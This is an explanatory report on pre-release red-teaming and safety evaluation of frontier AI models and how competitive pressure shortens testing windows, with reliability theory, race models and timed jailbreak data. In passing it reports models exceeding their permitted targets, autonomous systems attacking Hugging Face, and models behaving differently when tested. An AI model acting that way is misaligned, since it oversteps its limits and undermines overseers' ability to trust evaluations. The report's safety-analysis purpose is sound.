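# Red-teaming AI systems before release under commercial pressure to ship quickly

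## From finished model to public release

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or probing an AI system to find harmful behaviour or ways past its protections. Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, red-team a new model before releasing it and often ask outsiders to do the same. They mostly look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for weak protections around those abilities. Much of this work happens in the last weeks before launch, when the company has already paid to develop the model but has not yet begun selling it. Each extra week of testing delays sales and may let a rival launch first, while its value to the testers is harder to estimate.

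### The weeks before a release

Testing can start before a model is finished. Training produces checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved along the way, and testers can work on a late one while engineers are still adjusting the model's behaviour. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Starting early gives testers more time, but results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the version released to the public.

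Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every new frontier model next goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests used as proxies for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI decides in advance what score would be worrying. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several departments. The panel can ask for more evidence from "deep dives", which include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies and outside evaluations. OpenAI said it chose this design partly because it was releasing better models more often and wanted tests that could keep up, with periodic deeper work to check that the automated scores were valid.

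The results determine how much work follows. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical model introduces a way of causing such harm that has no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at either level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from giving harmful help: training it to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, and account controls.

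Testers then look for jailbreaks, which are inputs or methods that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They look above all for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. Some of this is automated red-teaming, which uses models and computing power instead of people to search for jailbreaks. Staff describe the safeguards, the evidence for each one and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report.

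External evaluators (organisations outside the developer that test a model) get access at some point before release. The time they have to test, from first access until their findings are due, varies from launch to launch. Their findings may lead engineers to retrain the model, add a classifier or tighten a rule on accounts. Someone then has to check that the fix works and has not broken anything else. A finding that arrives two days before launch leaves time to change a classifier but hardly any for more training.

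After the repairs, the developer conducts an internal safety review, decides whether to release the model, and publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September 2026, the day the model launched, covers jailbreaks, deception, obedience to restrictions and dangerous capabilities. It includes outside results from the government-run UK AI Security Institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a successor model, has a change log.

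In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few vetted users first and widens it as evidence comes in. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model to a limited set of organisations that day and to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". This was a staged release only in a weak sense, because OpenAI announced the wider access before it could have learned much from the first customers.

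Companies also use models for real work before launch day. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a separate internal deployment stage, between research and public release, in which the company tests alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) and closely monitors the model's behaviour. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examines the risks from AI agents already at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Testing before public release therefore cannot prevent harm that a model causes inside the company first, unless some of the testing happens before internal use.

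### Three kinds of test

The term "safety testing" covers at least three activities, which need different methods and sometimes different versions of the model.

To measure what a model can do, evaluators need to get the best possible performance from it, as a determined attacker would. If a model declines to answer questions about a virus, its low score reflects its refusal training rather than its knowledge. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, and give it tools and supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a model after its release.

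Testing whether safeguards hold requires the complete system that customers will use, with refusals, classifiers and monitoring switched on. OpenAI used to re-run its capability tests on the safeguarded model, but it dropped that approach as flawed in 2025, presumably because ordinary test questions don't try to get around refusals. A model could refuse every one of them and still give way to the first competent attacker. OpenAI's newer list of possible measures includes how often red-teamers succeed with given resources, how long staff take to patch a known jailbreak, and whether a red-teamer can open a certain number of accounts without being detected.

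Some pre-release tests check whether a model behaves as intended when no user is trying to misuse it. For Astra, OpenAI built a test with difficult or impossible tasks to see whether the model would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after its own autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A perfect score is good evidence about that kind of failure but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. A model may also recognise a test and act differently in it, so some evaluators ask to read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer.

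A good result on one kind of test cannot replace the others. A model with strong safeguards against criminals may still go beyond its instructions on an honest customer's computer, so OpenAI's framework sets separate safeguards for malicious users and for a misaligned model.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before February 2025, describes a pilot scheme for testing models in three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, evaluators spend another one to two weeks on hand-built attacks, attempts to draw out hidden abilities and some expert red-teaming. Full expert red-teaming and "human uplift" studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search, can take several more weeks. Run one after another, the tiers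 take a month or longer. The institute called them an ideal end state and was unsure how far quick tests could replace slow ones. Better automation may have shortened the first tier since then.

Some of the delay is hard to remove with money. A virologist can hold only so many conversations with a model in a day, and UK AISI noted that its red-teamers usually tried each scenario just once. When a model reaches the top of a benchmark, as Astra did by scoring 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, someone has to write a harder test to measure how much further its ability goes. Long tasks for AI agents use a lot of computing power, and an outside team working through the developer's interface may also run into rate limits, which cap how many requests it can send in a given time. If engineers retrain the model after a finding, the earlier results no longer describe the version being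 released, and testers need to repeat at least some of the tests.

### Who tests and who decides

The developer's own staff run the core tests. How OpenAI organises this work is disputed. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. Developers also hire specialists. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who worked through their own biological scenarios with a helpful-only model and judged how much it would help a novice.

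External evaluators tend to specialise. METR measures how long and complex a task an AI agent can complete by itself. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model deceives people in pursuit of its own ends. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology, and Irregular tests their skill at cyberattack. Governments take part through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Evaluators do not always need the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations done in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic, and one study of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that METR carried out without company involvement.

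Outsiders who test a model before release depend on the access the developer gives them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought and a version it called "railfree", presumably one without the usual guardrails. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. OpenAI normally has assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers all of them payment, which some decline, and no payment depends on the result. Even so, an evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish would struggle to warn the public if the company objected.

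In November 2026 OpenAI announced that "embedded assessors" from four outside organisations would have access to some internal models, training processes and employees. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compared this with the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this work yet and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

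At OpenAI, both the outsiders and the Safety Advisory Group only advise. Once it has both reports, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or narrower conditions of release. The chief executive or a designee then decides. OpenAI states that leadership can act without the group's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. On paper, the group's influence therefore depends on the quality of its evidence and the record it leaves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, strengthens that record somewhat by requiring OpenAI to document why it considers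 the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement.

Test results can change the terms of a release. OpenAI at first thought that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days before the launch, after further evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach that level and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework had set no standard for safeguards at that level and called for a halt to further development until one existed. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing a new version of the framework in August and had paused its largest planned training run in the meantime. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured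 safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, long before release.

### The pull of the launch date

Commercial pressure on these decisions comes from several sources, most visibly rivals. OpenAI introduced Astra on 3 September 2026 as the world's most intelligent model, a selling point that lasts only until a competitor launches a better one. METR dated its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 nineteen days later. New models also help sell subscriptions and paid API access, and investors who have paid for data centres expect that revenue to grow. Customers plan around releases too. The launch announcement quotes the makers of Devin, a coding agent, who were building Astra into their product on launch day, and a delay at that point would upset their schedule as well as OpenAI's.

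OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the other developer.

One view is that a developer should release a model only when tests support the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, and should otherwise wait. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of the twelve published company policies include conditions for halting deployment.

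The other is iterative deployment, the policy of releasing early and often and using what is learned from real use to improve safeguards. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for it on the basis that progress is continuous. If each system is a modest step beyond the last, it argues, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

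A company can hold both views at once, as OpenAI does, and still have to settle how many weeks to allow. The evidence on that question is of several kinds:

- Mathematical theory can predict how quickly the returns from further testing fall off, if its assumptions about how failures are distributed are right.
- Timed attacks record how long particular people or programs needed to break particular safeguards.
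- Published testing windows reveal how long outsiders had, though not what they would have found with longer.
- Version histories allow a comparison between the pace of updates and the pace of tests, and sometimes between the model tested and the model on sale.
- Case reports of hurried, delayed and cancelled releases give the reasons behind individual decisions, but the cases that become public are probably not typical.
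- Studies of deadlines in medicine and software draw on many more decisions with known outcomes than AI can offer, at the cost of some doubt about how well the lessons carry over.

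## What theory says about how long to test

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 test conversations with a new model and none of them goes wrong. The model may still fail sometimes, but too rarely for the tests to have caught it. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if n random trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 30,000 conversations the limit is 1 in 10,000, so a service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still produce up to 10,000 failures a day.

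The rule comes from a short calculation. If each conversation fails with probability p, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Halving the limit takes twice as many tests, so showing that a failure rate is very low takes a huge number of them. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, this developer would need 300 million clean conversations, or three full days of the service's traffic.

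Drug trials raise the same problem with side effects that nobody observed. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes the rule of three as a regulatory requirement for setting an upper limit on their risk. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising evidence of harm, adds two questions for any trial that reports no adverse effects: how thorough were its methods for detecting harm, and how many patients did it follow, and for how long? Both apply to AI tests. If an automated grader detects only half of the bad answers, the limit from 30,000 clean conversations doubles to 1 in 5,000. If every test conversation was short, the result is weak evidence about an agent that works alone for a day.

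The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use, but red-teamers pick the prompts they think most likely to cause a failure. If they find no failures in a week, that is probably more reassuring than 30,000 ordinary chats without one, but no formula can convert it into a failure rate because nobody knows how their prompts compare with those future attackers will choose.

Attackers search for prompts that work rather than sending random messages. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards, most ordinary users will never type it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. The failure rate in ordinary use is therefore the right measure for accidents, but for misuse it matters more how long a motivated person needs to find a jailbreak.

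### Why later weeks find less

When testers find a fault, engineers repair it and testing continues. The chance that a given fault remains after t random tests is e^(−Et), where E is the chance that any one test triggers it. A fault that shows up in 1 test out of 100 has less than a 1% chance of remaining after 500 tests.

Large systems improve much more slowly, because they contain many faults of very different rarity. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) presents a model to explain this. In the model, a large system's failure rate falls only as about k/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and k is a constant that depends on the system's initial quality and how much of it the tests cover.

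This happens because testing removes the most common faults first. After 1,000 tests, almost all the faults that show up once in 10 or once in 100 tests are gone, and most of the remaining failures come from faults that show up about once in 1,000. After 10,000 tests, the once-in-10,000 faults are the main problem. In general, after t tests, most failures come from faults that show up about once in t tests. The number of faults with failure rate near ε is proportional to k/ε, so each tenfold range of failure rates contains roughly the same number of faults. Each fault contributes ε to the failure rate and survives t tests with probability e^(−εt). Adding up ε × k/ε × e^(−εt) over all values of ε gives a total failure rate of k/t.

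Doubling the testing time therefore halves the failure rate, however long the developer has already tested. A second week of testing cuts the rate by half, while an eleventh cuts it by about 9%. The number of faults found grows with the logarithm of testing time, so testers find as many new faults in the second week as in weeks three and four combined, or in weeks five through eight combined.

There is decent evidence for this in ordinary software. The engineer Adams measured the pattern in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Brady and colleagues report that his figures for a large number of commercial products fit their predicted distribution over several factors of ten, except for the most frequent faults, whose numbers followed a steeper curve. Safety engineers have a similar rule of thumb that anyone who wants a system to run for a million hours between failures has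 to test it for at least a million hours. Ross Anderson, one of Brady's co-authors, quotes it in a later textbook chapter, *System Evaluation and Assurance*.

The basic model assumes that engineers trace every failure to its cause and repair it correctly. Brady and colleagues show that the result still holds if some repairs fail, but it would not hold if developers kept adding new faults. According to *System Evaluation and Assurance*, software engineers estimate that rewriting code brings back about 20% of the old bugs unless automated tests catch them. A product that changes constantly gets steadily more reliable only if testers remove faults faster than developers add them.

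The way testers divide the work also matters. If a team spends all its tests on one tenth of a program, that tenth becomes as reliable as if the team had run ten times as many tests across the whole program, but the other nine tenths don't improve. Brady and colleagues add that, in their experience, when one team has tested software to the point of diminishing returns, another team often finds several important bugs quite quickly. They conclude that different testers should work in parallel. This helps a developer with only three weeks, because t in the formula measures the amount of testing, not calendar days. Five teams with different backgrounds can do a lot in that time, though they can't do much to speed up steps that have to happen in order, such as retesting a model after a repair.

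A developer can also estimate how much its testers missed. *System Evaluation and Assurance* describes planting known errors in a program. If testers find 70 of 100 planted errors along with 70 genuine ones, about 30 genuine ones probably remain. Comparing the findings of two red teams gives a similar estimate. Suppose each team finds 20 jailbreaks and only five appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's jailbreaks, so if it found a quarter of all of them, there are about 80, and 45 are still undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because the jailbreaks that both teams found are likely to be the easy ones. Even so, the overlap is better evidence about whether to continue testing than the number of jailbreaks found.

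### Attackers without a deadline

Halving a failure rate benefits ordinary users but may make little difference to someone looking for a single way in. Anderson illustrates this in *Why Information Security is Hard* with a large program that contains 1,000,000 bugs, each of which shows up on average once in 1,000,000,000 hours of testing. An attacker with a day job tests for 1,000 hours a year. The defender works for an army, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, and gets 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

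A million bugs that each appear once in a billion hours together produce one failure every 1,000 hours. The attacker therefore finds about one bug in the first year. The defender does 10,000 times as much work and finds about 10,000 of the million bugs, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is 1%. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which is ten times too high. Anderson's textbook chapter has the right figures.) To have an even chance of finding the attacker's bug first, the defender would need a head start of about 69 years.

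Anderson considers some ways around this problem. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but an attacker could make up for that with 100 helpers or a black market for trading discoveries. A single repair might remove a large class of bugs at once. Engineers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely, but Anderson doubted that vendors would, because it would make work harder for the developers whose applications they wanted.

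Much of this also applies to language models. A model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, and testers and attackers find different things because they search in different ways. Even after fixing a thousand jailbreaks, a developer can't be sure that the next one an attacker finds will be among them.

The analogy is weakest on independence, because Anderson's million bugs are unrelated, whereas jailbreaks tend to come in families. If a model answers dangerous requests when they are presented as fiction, thousands of different stories will probably work, and one round of training or one classifier may stop most of them. *System Evaluation and Assurance* makes the same point about ordinary software, saying that if 90% of the vulnerabilities are of one type and a new tool catches that type, they count as a single vulnerability in the theoretical model. It adds that engineers took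 many years to partly fix the type it uses as an example, and that new types kept appearing in the meantime. Families also help attackers, because a universal jailbreak gives whoever finds it a whole range of dangerous answers, while each of Anderson's bugs opens only one hole.

A programmer can often correct a few lines of conventional software and leave the rest alone, but retraining a model can change how it behaves on requests that had nothing to do with the original fault. This effectively reduces t in the k/t formula. A separate classifier is easier to change without disturbing the model, though it can introduce new mistakes.

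But unlike the army in Anderson's example, a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for attacks and update the safeguards for every user at once. If the company notices a jailbreak within hours, it may not matter much that testers missed it, provided that a few hours of access can't do irreparable harm. This is a good argument for iterative deployment where mistakes are recoverable. It doesn't apply to a model whose weights people can download, since the developer can't repair copies that other people hold.

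Automated red-teaming gives defenders vastly more hours of testing, but it may not give them an advantage over attackers, for a reason Anderson explains in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*. Suppose a new tool makes every fault ten times easier to find. Testers then remove more faults before release, but attackers with the same tool find the remaining ones ten times faster, and in Anderson's idealised model the two effects cancel exactly. The tool helps defenders on balance if they get it first, or if it relies on access that attackers lack, such as the AI model's weights or its hidden chain of thought. Developers often have both advantages before a launch. Researchers have measured directly on language models how quickly attacks succeed as effort rises, and those measurements are a better guide than any analogy with Windows.

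### Choosing a release date

The k/t result leads to a simple, entirely illustrative model of the release decision. Let c be the cost to the developer of each day of delay. Suppose that the expected harm after release is A/t, where t is the number of days of testing and A is larger for models that are more dangerous or more widely used. The total cost is then:

ct + A/t

After t days of testing, another day costs c and reduces expected harm by about A/t². The developer should stop when these are equal, at t = √(A/c).

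If A = 3,600 and c = 1 (invented figures, with money in millions of dollars), the best testing time is 60 days. If a close rival raises the cost of delay to 4 a day, it falls to 30 days. If the developer also bears only a quarter of the harm, because the rest falls on strangers who can never claim against it, A is effectively 900 and the best time for the developer is 15 days.

| Situation | Cost of delay per day | Share of harm borne by developer | Days of testing | Expected harm to everyone |
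|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | 1 | All | 60 | 60 |
| Close rival | 4 | All | 30 | 120 |
| Close rival, limited liability | 4 | A quarter | 15 | 240 |

Whether the 30-day window is a mistake depends on why delay became more expensive. If customers lose four times as much by waiting for a useful product, society bears that loss and 30 days is the right answer. If the developer only fears losing sales to a rival, most of its loss is the rival's gain, and society still loses about 1 per day of delay. Counting that loss and all of the harm, society's total loss is 120 with 60 days of testing, 150 with 30 days and 255 with 15. People who argue for faster releases and people who argue for longer testing often seem to disagree about how much society loses per day of delay, with the first group thinking of the benefits that users miss and the second of market share.

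In the model, the total cost changes little near the best release date. With no rival, releasing after 45 days instead of 60 raises it by only about 4%, while releasing after five days raises it sixfold. If the model is roughly right, whether to test for a few days or a few weeks matters much more than the last week of a long testing window.

Testing doesn't reduce some kinds of harm. If a determined attacker will find a jailbreak whatever the testers do, the resulting harm adds a fixed amount to the total cost, which doesn't change the best value of t. It does affect whether the developer should release the model and how much it should spend on monitoring and account controls. More red-teaming can therefore be pointless even when the model is too dangerous to release.

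The best testing time also depends on the assumption that harm falls as 1/t. If harm falls only as 1/√t, from the same starting point of 3,600 after one day, the best testing time with c = 1 rises from 60 days to about 148. So much risk remains after two months that further testing is still worthwhile, even though progress is slow.

Software engineers have studied the release-date problem for decades. Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, credit Okumoto and Goel with first treating it as a matter of costs and benefits, in work that dates from 1980. As Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009) explain in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, the classical model starts with a expected number of faults, and testers find them at a rate proportional to how many are left. After testing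 for time T, they have found a(1 − e^(−bT)) of them, where b is the detection rate for each fault. Repairing a fault costs c₁ before release and c₂ afterwards, and each unit of testing time costs c₃, which can include the cost of delay. For a product with a long life, the total cost is lowest at:

T = (1/b) × ln[ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃]

An example makes the difference from the square-root model clearer. Suppose a program starts with 100 faults, testers have a 5% chance per day of finding each remaining fault, and a repair costs 1 before release and 10 after it. (Huang and Lyu report that repairs after release usually cost about ten times as much.) If a day of testing costs 1, it is best to release after about 76 days, when around two faults remain. If a day costs 4, it is best to release after about 48 days, when around nine remain. If a day costs 45 or more, the developer should release the program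 untested. Awasthi and Chaudhary note this possibility and also the opposite one, that the developer should never release the system if repairs after release are expensive enough compared with its usefulness.

The square-root model never recommends zero testing, because it treats the harm from an untested system as unlimited. Real systems fall somewhere between this model and the classical one, but the classical model is probably too optimistic for AI in other respects. It assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, which is why testing works so quickly in it. Huang and Lyu list among the standard assumptions that engineers remove each fault immediately, correctly and without introducing new ones. The classical model also counts the developer's repair costs but not the damage to other people, which would matter far more if an AI system's first serious failure helped someone make a weapon.

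Real software still has many faults when testing ends. Huang and Lyu use data on a database program of about 1.3 million lines. Engineers had removed 328 faults from it after 19 weeks of testing, but the eventual total was 358, so about 8% were left. For a military command system, the total rose from 136 faults after 21 weeks to 188 after three and a half years, so 28% were left at 21 weeks.

Some faults are also cheaper to find after release. Anderson considers a company that begins with salaried testers, who find fewer bugs as time goes on, so each bug costs more to find. At some point it makes sense to give an unfinished version to outside volunteers. There may be tens of thousands of them, they are more like the eventual users, and they soon do far more testing than the employees did. This is essentially the theoretical case for staged release, which works if the damage a fault does to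 a volunteer is small compared with the cost of finding it in-house. That seems plausible for a model that gives bad travel advice, but much less so for one that can help with a biological weapon, where even a few untrustworthy users could do unacceptable harm.

### How rivals shorten the window

So far this section has treated the cost of delay as fixed. In a race, a developer loses more by delaying when its competitors hurry to release.

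Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0, teams value a rival's success as much as their own, and at e = 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster.

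When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because cutting safety gains a team less when skill counts for more.

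Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

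Information raises the risk here because teams use it to decide when to gamble on safety. A team that knows it is weak has to cut safety to have any chance, and a leader that knows its nearest rival is close behind can't be careful without risking its lead. Enmity also makes a large difference. Halving it to 0.5 lowers the risk with five teams to 20%, 44% and 45% respectively.

There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams slightly reduces the risk, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

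If s stands for how much of the needed testing a developer does, the model gives a reason to expect shorter testing windows when several companies are close together. Its percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because it has one race, one prize and one chance of disaster, while real developers release a new AI system every few months and usually survive coming second. It also assumes that precautions always slow development, but some testing finds problems that would have delayed the product anyway.

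Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, raise a more basic doubt about whether being first is always an advantage. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to become clearer, and some studies find that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. If so, racing is much less attractive. Their own analysis assumes that going first is at least moderately valuable, which they present as a pessimistic scenario. They also point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Companies would then remain under pressure, but they would have repeated chances to build trust and to punish a rival that cuts corners.

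More recent models don't settle whether secrecy helps. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a two-company model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to sustain a slower pace. This seems to point the other way from the 2013 result, but the two are probably compatible. In a single race with no agreement, a company that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Companies trying to hold each other to a slower pace, however, need to see whether the other side is keeping to it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. This suggests that companies would do better to share how long and how carefully they test than how good their next model is.

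Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing can go on forever when the risk is low, but that a high risk rules it out, so it matters whether the companies believe in the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, which matches the older finding about the number of teams.

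Each of these models leaves out something that affects how long to test. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows for a lag between a company's internal and public capabilities, when pre-release testing takes place, but assumes that a new capability creates risk only after the lag ends. That assumption doesn't fit companies that use new models internally before launch. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed speed, so neither can shorten the wait by hiring more testers.

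Experiments can check whether players behave as the theory predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one such game. In each round, a company can develop safely, which moves it forward by 1 and costs money, or unsafely, which moves it forward by 1.5 and adds to its risk of a setback. The unsafe choice pays more in any single round. The race ends after an unknown number of rounds, when the leader gets the prize and only the leader faces the setback risk it has built up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players took more risks when they were behind, which fits the prediction of *Racing to the Precipice* that weaker teams gamble. This suggests watching the companies in second and third place at least as closely as the leader, although players in a game have much less to lose than a real company does.

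### Liability, reputation and paying customers

Drug companies also gain from getting to market quickly, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability, industry standards and the market make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In the square-root model, these forces increase the developer's share of A or add a charge for releasing early. Drug regulators also work to deadlines, which have some measurable effects on safety.

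Bank fraud shows how much it can matter who bears the losses. Anderson describes how American banks had to prove that a customer was wrong about a disputed cash-machine withdrawal, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. If AI works the same way, making developers pay for failures could lead them to test better as well as longer.

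Askell and colleagues give a condition for a company to keep up its precautions, which depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each earn 10 if both test fully and 4 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 12 and the careful company earns 2. Rushing then earns a company 2 more whatever its rival does, so both rush and earn 4 instead of 10.

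If a law costs any company that rushes 3 in expected damages, testing fully becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Customers have a weaker effect if they punish haste only when they can switch to a more careful company. If a company that rushes loses 4 in sales when its rival tests fully, and nothing when its rival also rushes, each company should test fully only if it thinks there is a better than even chance that the other will. Reputation can therefore keep companies testing fully if they already do, but it may not be enough to change an industry in which everybody is rushing.

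OpenAI's rule lets it relax its requirements after a less careful rival releases a system. This limits what OpenAI loses by being careful alone, which makes it easier to commit to careful testing. But it also means one company's haste could spread to others, depending on how strictly OpenAI applies the rule's conditions.

These forces are strongest when a failure hurts a paying customer who notices it quickly and knows whom to blame. If a coding agent deletes a client's files, for example, the client complains, cancels the contract and perhaps sues, and other clients hear about it. In such cases the developer has good commercial reasons to test for as long as the client would want, so outside pressure for longer testing may add little.

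A developer's incentives to test are weak when buyers can't judge safety or when the victims aren't buyers. Few customers can tell how well a developer has tested a model against misuse in biology, and most have no reason to pay for that testing, since the people at risk are strangers. It may also be hard to prove which company's model helped an attacker. Anderson argues that in markets where an early lead tends to last, the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is perfectly rational for the vendor. How far this applies to AI depends on how easily customers can switch between models.

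Independent testing can give buyers information they can't get themselves, but only if the testers have reason to be strict. *System Evaluation and Assurance* recounts that when European governments let vendors pay for their own computer-security evaluations, the vendors had an incentive to shop around for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions or took the least time. NASA instead had critical software checked by a competitor of the company that wrote it, and the competitor earned more for finding more bugs.

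Cooperation between companies has a mixed record too. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's inspection body, which experts generally regard as a success, with a less successful programme in the chemical industry. They suggest that the nuclear scheme may have worked better because a government regulator backed it and could impose real penalties.

Liability is also limited in the worst cases, because a company can't pay more than it has. Askell and colleagues note that this gives companies a reason to underweight catastrophic risks. If a disaster would cost ten times what the developer could pay, the developer bears at most a tenth of the harm, and the testing window in the earlier example shrinks from 60 days to 19, even if the developer has no rivals and a court is certain to find it liable.

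## Timed attacks and repeated attempts

The value of another week of red-teaming depends on how long it takes to break a model's safeguards. Government testers in Britain measure this by posing as attackers and recording how many hours of expert work they need to find a universal jailbreak.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system. Finding one in the second took over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

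The two times measure slightly different things. The red-teamers broke the first system with a vulnerability that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time its discoverer spent finding it. For the second system, they had to develop a new jailbreak. If someone published that seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes to break the system, until the developer blocked the method. Part of the 40-fold rise probably comes from developers fixing known vulnerabilities, which is easier than making new ones hard to find.

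Each time is also based on a single success. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work. One success after 7 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average time of anywhere from about 2 hours to about 280. The rise itself is less likely to be due to luck. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first in only about one comparison in 43. But UK AISI presented this pair as an example of progress after studying more than 30 systems, so the typical rise may well be smaller.

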